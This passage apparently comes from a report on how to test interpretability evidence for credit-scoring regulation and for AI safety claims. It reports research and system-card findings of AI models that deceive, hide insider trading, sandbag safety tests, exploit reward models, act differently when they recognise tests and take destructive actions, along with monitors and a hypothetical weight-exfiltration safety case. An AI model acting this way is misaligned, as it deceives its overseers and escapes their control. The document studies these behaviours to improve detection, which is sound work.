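The statuses of the drafts on transparency and conformity assessment come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The comment period for human oversight comes from the German standards body DIN's page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

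EN 18286 is the only standard that currently gives a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the EU AI Act. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption covers Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Good procedures make it more likely that an interpretability method works, but the method itself still has to be tested. A provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still use a method that gives false explanations, if its procedures didn't require testing them.

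The other standards may arrive late. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, about three months later. CEN expects to publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027. If the Commission takes as long to cite that standard, providers will have about three months to use it before the credit scoring rules apply in December 2027. The transparency draft, which matters more for explanations, is further behind than the logging draft.

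Outsiders have difficulty following this work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported in November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed. Price is another obstacle. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, which is a lot for a refused applicant who wants to know what her bank's staff are supposed to understand.

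Until the Commission cites a standard on transparency or human oversight, assessors must work directly from the Act. They can ask for the Annex IV documentation, use ISO/IEC 12792 for consistent terms, and adopt ETSI's list of mandatory documents. They can also consult the drafts, but CEN warns that these may change without notice. None of these texts specifies how to test an explanation, so assessors should add tests like the ones described earlier and disclose their pass marks. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do its own conformity assessment. The assessor will therefore often work for the company that chose the explanation method, so it is especially important that someone else can repeat the tests.

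### Qualifying a tool that produces safety evidence

Aviation and car engineers already have rules for software that produces safety evidence. If an engineer uses a program to search an aircraft's software for a certain kind of error and skips the manual check, an error could go unnoticed because of a bug in the program. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, therefore requires engineers to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for a stated use.

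Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers similarly ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the vehicle or hide one and, if so, how likely someone would be to notice. A tool needs more evidence if its faults could be dangerous and would probably go unnoticed.

Both texts were written for conventional software, but an interpretability method can play the same role as the engineer's search program. Suppose a lender wants to show that its model doesn't use mother tongue. It runs SHAP, gets a value of zero for mother tongue on every record, and skips any direct test. SHAP is then the only safeguard against a discriminatory model, so under aviation standards the lender would have to qualify it.

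To do this, the lender would first have to state exactly what the tool is for. It might require the tool to flag any model whose score changes by more than one point when only the applicant's mother tongue changes. The lender would then have to say what the tool's output means, which would be difficult for LIME because it has no definition of a correct explanation.

SHAP has a clear definition but could fail the stated requirement. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model's score can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero. A lender that checks enough varied records would probably notice the dependence, but qualification requires evidence that it would.

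The most direct evidence would come from testing the interpretability tool on models for which the correct finding is already known. An engineer can take a working credit model and add a hidden rule that deducts three points from Finnish speakers. She can also build a model that ignores mother tongue by leaving that input disconnected. She then checks whether the tool flags every model with a hidden rule, and how often it wrongly flags the others.

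How many models does she need? If the tool misses a share p of the hidden rules, the chance that it catches all n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%. If a tool catches all 299, she can therefore be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of rules like these. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 models. This is feasible for small credit models, since she can vary the hidden rule automatically.

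A rule that an engineer adds by hand may be easier to find than one that a network learned by combining place of residence with shopping habits. LIME's uneven performance in Blattner and Spiess's tests also suggests that results from simple test models may not carry over to the lender's own model. The engineer should build the test models with the same structure and data as the real one, and include rules that matter only in combination with other features. Qualification applies to one version of a tool with particular settings, so if the lender changes the reference group for SHAP, it needs to run the tests again.

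DO-178C doesn't require a tool to be qualified if someone verifies its output, which is often easier. Suppose a search program suggests that an applicant would have been approved with an income of £45,000. The lender can check this by running the model once at that income. If the model approves her, the statement is true even if the search program has bugs. The lender would need more evidence to claim that £45,000 is the lowest income at which she would be approved.

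In the mother tongue example too, the lender can avoid SHAP by rerunning the model on altered records or using a verifier. A claim about the "main reason" for a refusal is harder to check this way because it depends on the reference group. An assessor should therefore reserve qualification for claims that nobody can check more directly.

### Explainability objectives in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written explainability objectives for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, treats the needs of engineers and accident investigators separately from those of pilots and other users.

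The company applying for approval should identify which engineers and investigators need an explanation, what they need it for and which methods will provide it. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. It should also record enough data for investigators to explain its behaviour after a flight.

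Explanations for pilots should be clear and unambiguous, have a suitable level of detail, and arrive in time to be useful. Pilots should be able to use them to judge whether the system's output is appropriate. This is more specific than the AI Act's requirement that overseers "properly understand" a system, because the company has to consider a particular person doing a particular task.

TaxiNet, the network that steers a taxiing aircraft, shows why monitoring inputs counts as part of explainability. Suppose snow covers the runway markings and the system was not designed for snow. A pilot with a few seconds to react would benefit more from a warning that the camera image is outside the system's limits than from a map of the pixels that influenced the steering. The warning is also easier to test, because an engineer can give the system 1,000 images of snowy runways and count how many trigger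 the warning.

These objectives are a good model for assessors in other fields, but they don't test faithfulness. EASA requires the company to document its interpretability methods but sets no general figure for how often their explanations must be right. A bank that copied the objectives would know better when not to trust its credit model, but it would still need its own way to check the reasons in a refusal letter.

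### Bank supervision

Banks answer to outside supervisors, who expect them to manage the risk that their models are wrong and can require them to change or stop using a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on managing this risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly, but that many other requirements imply it. Senior managers must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document a model's logic and limitations, and independent validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound.

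These requirements suit a scorecard, because a validator can see that it deducts 20 points for a recent default and ask whether 20 is reasonable. A deep neural network doesn't list rules like this for the validator to check. The validator can still test the network's accuracy, but that doesn't show whether its reasoning will remain sound in a recession unlike anything in the training data.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the guidance requires banks to apply stricter checks to riskier models, and that complexity makes a model riskier. The need for explanation is therefore greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Dutch authorities cited in the paper also note that models used to calculate a bank's capital must produce "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model's unintuitive estimate may be more accurate than a traditional model's.

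Models from outside suppliers make this worse. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators differ in how they handle this. For these models, the American guidance of 2011 lets a bank rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes and on comparisons with other models. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model must not consider it fit for purpose. Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every large language model, since not even the developers fully understand them.

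Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which banks should first justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing how the two perform under very different conditions. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better and its explainability falls only slightly short, the supervisor could grant a waiver. The bank would then need other safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and automatic shutoffs for extreme situations.

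When a bank uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold, supervisors could limit the model to certain kinds of loan or set a stricter output floor. An output floor keeps the bank's capital requirement from falling below a set percentage of what a standard formula gives. Suppose the standard formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million. With a floor of 80%, the bank must hold €80 million. The supervisor doesn't have to understand why the model arrived at €60 million, because the floor limits the damage if the model is wrong.

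This is a sensible way to protect depositors and the financial system, but it would do nothing for a refused applicant. A bank with plenty of capital can still have her address wrong, and a human overseer can't tell her the real reason for the refusal if nobody knows it. A supervisor can accept other safeguards in place of an explanation that was only a means of controlling the bank's risk, but not in place of reasons that the GDPR or Regulation B entitles the applicant to receive. If supervisors adopt these waivers, they should state that the bank's duties to customers still apply.

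The paper also suggests that banks use several explanation methods together, because one may not be informative enough. This makes sense if the methods explain different things. For example, SHAP shows how a score divides among factors, while a counterfactual shows what would change the score. If the methods explain the same thing, the bank should decide in advance which one it will use. Otherwise, it could pick the result its supervisor would like best.

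Advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which the paper summarises, has a similar weakness. In its example, an insurer tells a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her vehicle 30% and her location 20%. Like the reasons given for refusing a loan, these percentages depend on a comparison group, which the insurer doesn't identify.

US guidance on model risk changed in April 2026, after the paper came out. The new guidance leaves out generative AI, so a bank can't use it to work out what evidence it needs for a large language model that summarises loan applications. This will matter more as banks use these models for work that affects lending decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will also need training to evaluate what banks submit. Even a readable model can be hard to understand, and a supervisor who has never calculated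 a SHAP value is unlikely to spot a badly chosen reference group.

### Toolkits that test compliance

Several organisations have built software to help companies test AI systems against principles or laws. Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with questions about how a company develops and manages its system. Its explainability test uses methods such as SHAP to show which features influenced a model's outputs. Companies using such software don't have to write their own test code, and assessors can compare the reports more easily because they share a format.

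The AI Verify test produces an explanation but does not check whether it is right. If SHAP is unsuitable for a claim, running it from a well-designed toolkit won't change that. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a company can complete the test whatever the chart looks like. An assessor who receives an AI Verify report should check the chart, perhaps by resetting the features it ranks highest and rerunning the model.

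Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in 2024. It translates the EU's AI Act into tests for large language models. Under interpretability, it mainly measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated.

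Calibration is worth measuring because it helps a deployer decide when to rely on an answer. It fits the narrow reading of Article 13 discussed earlier, but it is not evidence of compliance with Article 86, because even a perfectly calibrated score can come without reasons for the answer.

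## Evidence from inside large language models in safety claims

COMPL-AI's calibration test uses only a model's answers. Developers of large language models increasingly cite the model's internal activity as well, for example to show whether it was being deceptive. An assessor can't ask for a formal proof of such a claim, because methods for proving claims about circuits don't yet work on models this large. Researchers therefore test the claim on a sample of texts and estimate how often it fails. The estimate applies only to similar texts, so the sample has to resemble the texts people will give the model.

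Some of these claims explain a mechanism, such as "these components determine which name comes next". Others detect a property, such as "the model is being deceptive in this conversation". A detector can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces the deception. It is also easier to check than an explanation of a mechanism, because a tester can run it on conversations already known to be deceptive or not and count its mistakes, whereas there are no known correct answers for the mechanisms of a real language model.

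### Statistical tests of circuits

Much of the research on circuits uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. In another task, Greater-Than, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Both tasks have published circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters.

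Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the whole model as the other way round. Shi and colleagues accept any probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after researchers disable the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the whole model's scores.
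- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove parts of them.

The tests covered six known circuits. Engineers had built two of these into a model by hand, so the right answer was known for those two.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
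|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continues a repeated phrase) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicts a variable name in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The only discovered circuits that passed any test came from very small models. The other two, the Greater-Than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

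An assessor should also be careful with passes. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show that it fails, so a faulty circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 30% of prompts, when the permitted range is 40% to 60%. With 20 prompts, a simple equivalence test at the usual 5% level would pass it 89% of the time. With 300 prompts, it would pass about 3% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their own tests let bad circuits through. For a safety claim, it would be better to reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the true figure lies within the permitted range, so that a developer with too little data would fail.

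Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the same mistake with neural networks. A researcher applies the interpretability method to N networks with randomised weights and counts how many of them, k, yield an explanation that fits at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then:

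(1 + k) / (1 + N)

If none of 99 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 0.01. This test adds a probability to the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. As with that check, passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness score. To compute it, they replace all activity outside a circuit and measure how close the resulting output probabilities are to the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that this score can favour the wrong circuit. They scored pairs of equal-sized circuits on 100 prompts, then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for the Greater-Than task, a valid year) on 100 new prompts. For circuits that four automatic methods had found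 on four language tasks, the better-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made pairs by swapping connections in published circuits. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when they used activity from other prompts, but 53.4% when they used zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher with zeros did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

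Geng and colleagues think part of the cause is that the replacement changes the circuit's own inputs, so a circuit can score well partly because it happens to cope with unnatural inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent misrankings they had selected, 96 reversed.

The researchers' own standard of comparison also involves replaced activity, so it does not directly show how the model behaves in normal use. One circuit can also match the model's output probabilities more closely than another yet match fewer of its top answers, and both measurements can be correct. In the swapped-connection experiment, the average loss from following the score was only 1 to 4 points on the four language tasks when the replacements came from other prompts. Still, because the measures can disagree, an assessor should choose the one that fits the claim. If a developer claims that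 a circuit determines whether the model refuses a request, the assessor should count how often the circuit's refusals match the model's.

Circuit researchers also compete on a common benchmark, MIB, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition that used it. One of its measures is the distance between the circuit's preference for the correct answer and the model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Zero is perfect. For Llama 3.1, the largest model, random circuits had a distance of about 0.74 on every task, and the best method for each task achieved:

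| Task for Llama 3.1 | Best distance |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.00 |
| IOI | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.09 |
| Easier school science questions | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.18 |

These are good results, but the fit gets worse as the tasks become less mechanical, and deciding whether to deceive a user is less mechanical than any of them. A low distance also may not mean the method has found the right circuit. The competition included networks whose true circuits are known. On these, one version of edge attribution patching scored 0.78 for recovering the true circuit, and a refined version scored 0.71 (higher is better). On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the refined version was much closer to the model, with a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.29. The two comparisons involve different networks, so this is only weak evidence that a method can be better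 at matching outputs but worse at finding the mechanism.

A sparse autoencoder, one of the most popular tools for looking inside language models, is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label the features according to the texts that activate them. *MIB* (2025) reports that, on its benchmark, these features were no better than the raw activations for locating the concepts a model uses. Methods that learned from labelled examples did better.

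*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits on six criteria, because a single faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of methods. This is a sensible precaution if the developer decides beforehand which criteria count. Otherwise, the developer could choose whichever criterion gives the most favorable result.

### Many explanations of one network

Even a perfect score would not identify a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

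They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. A place counted as a match only if changing its activity had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways between them.

The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

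These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. The evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a list, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted using rare words had different connections from those extracted using common words, but each also worked on the other kind of word, so the different connections may not mean that the models handle the two kinds differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

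Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The tests detected the difference. This makes it more believable that the 75 circuits do the same job, although the study can't rule out differences at a finer level than connections between components.

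In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much a circuit changes when researchers rerun the search on a resampled set of prompts. They repeated the search 100 times and calculated the overlap between each pair of circuits:

connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.561, which is what two circuits with 100 connections each would have if they shared about 72. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts. They were less stable in a model with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect, and one choice of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.086.

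Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing about 89 connections out of 100. The overlap would be useful to report but a poor pass mark, because Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can do the same thing. *Certified Circuits* avoids some of the instability by leaving out components that the search does not select reliably, with a guarantee that holds at 99.9% confidence. An assessor could also run each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. The assessor should check exactly what the developer ran, because some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

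A safety claim can hold even if there are several valid explanations of a model's behavior. Suppose a developer claims that its model decides whether to refuse a request without using the user's nationality, and 40 circuits pass the agreed tests. If none of the 40 uses nationality, the developer does not need to identify the real one. If three of them do, it must justify disregarding those three. Researchers could therefore support stronger safety claims by searching for many circuits and reporting what they have in common, rather than publishing only the best one.

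### The error rates of a detector

A probe is simpler to evaluate. To build one for deception, researchers record a model's activations while it produces honest and deceptive text, then train a small classifier to tell them apart. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained the probe on simple examples and tested it on more realistic ones, such as a model hiding insider trading from its manager or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

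These figures are impressive for such a simple tool, but the ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception. A novelist's requests for dialogue between two con artists might set off the probe much more often. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires a sample that resembles real use.

Suppose a developer runs a probe with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate on 100,000 conversations, and the model is deceptive in 1 of every 1,000.

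| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Having a reviewer check each alarm would also help. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% are correct, but the procedure then misses 14 or 15 deceptive conversations instead of 5.

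The probe is much better for reassurance about a single conversation. If it does not flag the conversation, the chance that the conversation is deceptive falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But most of this confidence comes from the assumption that deception was rare to begin with, and the developer would need separate evidence for that.

An assessor also needs to know how sure the developer is of the miss rate. The calculation is the same as for a tool tested on models with hidden rules. If the detector catches all of n independent deceptive cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate p is:

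p ≈ 3 / n

To establish a 1% upper limit on the miss rate, a developer therefore needs about 300 real positives with no misses. If the detector misses one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of real positives, so the developer needs about 470. The false alarm rate is far easier to establish because honest conversations are plentiful.

The cases have to be independent, but often they aren't. Researchers might write ten scenarios in which a model has a reason to lie and generate 30 variations of each. If the detector's results on variations of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. If the detector misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is then roughly 15%, not 1%.

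### Blind audits with a planted objective

Nobody has 300 confirmed examples of a language model that developed a hidden objective by accident, so researchers plant one and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first gave the model documents describing supposed errors in these programs, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about.

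Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model into revealing it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting. A developer auditing its own model may find no such documents, because an objective that arises by accident need not be described in the training data. All four teams also examined the same model, so they provide only one case for estimating how often audits miss a hidden objective. Even if every team had succeeded,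 the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would be 95%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain situations. Another group queried the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that were underperforming. Further training restored those models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration. However, it sometimes improved the other models too, so treating any improvement as evidence of deliberate underperformance would have produced some false positives.

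Planted cases can be easier to find than natural ones, because a short, narrow round of extra training may leave clearer traces in a network than an objective that forms gradually. They can also be harder to find, because the people who plant them may be trying to defeat particular tests. No general correction converts the miss rate for planted cases into the miss rate for natural ones, or the reverse.

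OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access and used these failures to design new tests before restoring limited access. Real failures like these are few, but they are probably also the best source of cases for testing detectors, because researchers can plant only the faults they think of.

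For now, planted cases are most useful for rejecting methods. An assessor has little reason to trust a detector with naturally occurring deception if it misses deception that researchers planted without trying to hide it. If the detector finds all n planted cases, the assessor can treat 3/n as the upper limit on its miss rate for similar faults, but should want other safeguards against different ones.

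### What developers' system cards and safety cases rely on

A system card is a document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes evidence from inside the model in some of its cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with sparse autoencoder features and two other methods. In the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, the analysis covered several kinds of concerning behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that card, the feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

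In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the models sometimes take reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses, it writes, indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

There is no agreed test for whether a model is "aware", but an outsider could test the weaker claim that features that respond to wrongdoing are active during these actions. A tester could check whether the same features stay inactive when the model does something harmless that involves similar words, such as deleting its own temporary files. Some features may also be active by chance. If researchers look through 10,000 features, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unusually active for an unrelated reason, about ten will be, and some of those might have suggestive labels. Comparing the results with those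 from randomised networks, or choosing the features in advance, would make the finding more convincing.

The claim is somewhat more credible because it counts against Anthropic's own product, and the company had little to gain by inventing it. Reassuring claims need more support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. It compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This approach is reasonable, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over. When a reassuring claim depends on internal evidence, readers need to know how often the methods would miss a problem, whereas to judge a claim that a problem was found, they mainly need the false alarm rate.

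Internal evidence is especially important when a model might behave differently because it recognises a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, relays Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so, which researchers who read only its answers would not notice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the later model's card still underestimates this problem. It also objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though this does not show that the model is unsafe.

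Both commentaries examine Anthropic's reasoning but do not repeat its measurements. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so an outsider cannot rerun a probe or check a feature's label unless the company arranges it. Query access is enough to check many claims about a credit model, but it does not help to check claims about activations.

OpenAI makes more limited use of internal evidence, to raise alerts. In August 2026, it announced that it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the system combines classifiers that run on activations with several stages of automated investigation. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they halt the process.

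This rule rightly stops the model when there is uncertainty, instead of letting it continue, but it could take a lot of staff time. If the classifiers had the same error rates as the probe in the earlier example, 100,000 processes would produce 1,094 alerts, and spending half an hour on each would take 547 hours. The later stages of investigation presumably exist to reduce that number. The rule does not address deception that triggers no alert, so a safety claim based on the system would still need a miss rate.

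Such a claim could form part of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. A safety case for running a model inside the company that built it might look like this:

1. Claim: the model will not copy its own weights to an outside server without staff stopping it.
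2. Argument: a monitor detects at least 99% of attempts, and the network connection is slow enough for staff to interrupt the rest.
3. Evidence: the monitor caught all 300 attempts in a test.
4. Assumptions: the 300 attempts were independent, they resembled what this model would do, and the model did not behave differently because it recognised the test.

The structure helps because an assessor can challenge each line separately. Here the assumptions are the weakest part. The slow connection is ordinary engineering, and anyone with access to the building can measure it. A developer with doubtful evidence about activations can therefore strengthen its case by relying more on such limits and using the probe as an extra precaution that the argument does not depend on.

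### The EU code of practice and American state law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight.

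Developers can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the models with the greatest risks, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations with high scientific rigour, including reproducible results. It does not require developers to use interpretability, and it sets no maximum miss rate for probes. But a developer that cites a probe in its risk assessment should have to test it as rigorously as any other evaluation, and a probe with no published error rates would be hard to defend.

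The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. After a model's release, developers should give these evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is generous for testing behaviour, but it doesn't include the activations needed to rerun a probe, so an evaluator may have to negotiate for them.

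California's law relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also state how involved outside evaluators were. The law does not require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider checked its internal evidence. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

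California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could be its most important rule for interpretability. A developer might write that its probe found no sign of deception but leave out that the probe missed half of the planted cases in an internal test. The statement would be literally true, but it would give readers reassurance that the evidence does not support. A regulator could argue that it is misleading, while the developer could rely on the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That defence would be much harder to sustain if system cards normally reported the numbers of positive cases, misses and false alarms beside every such claim.
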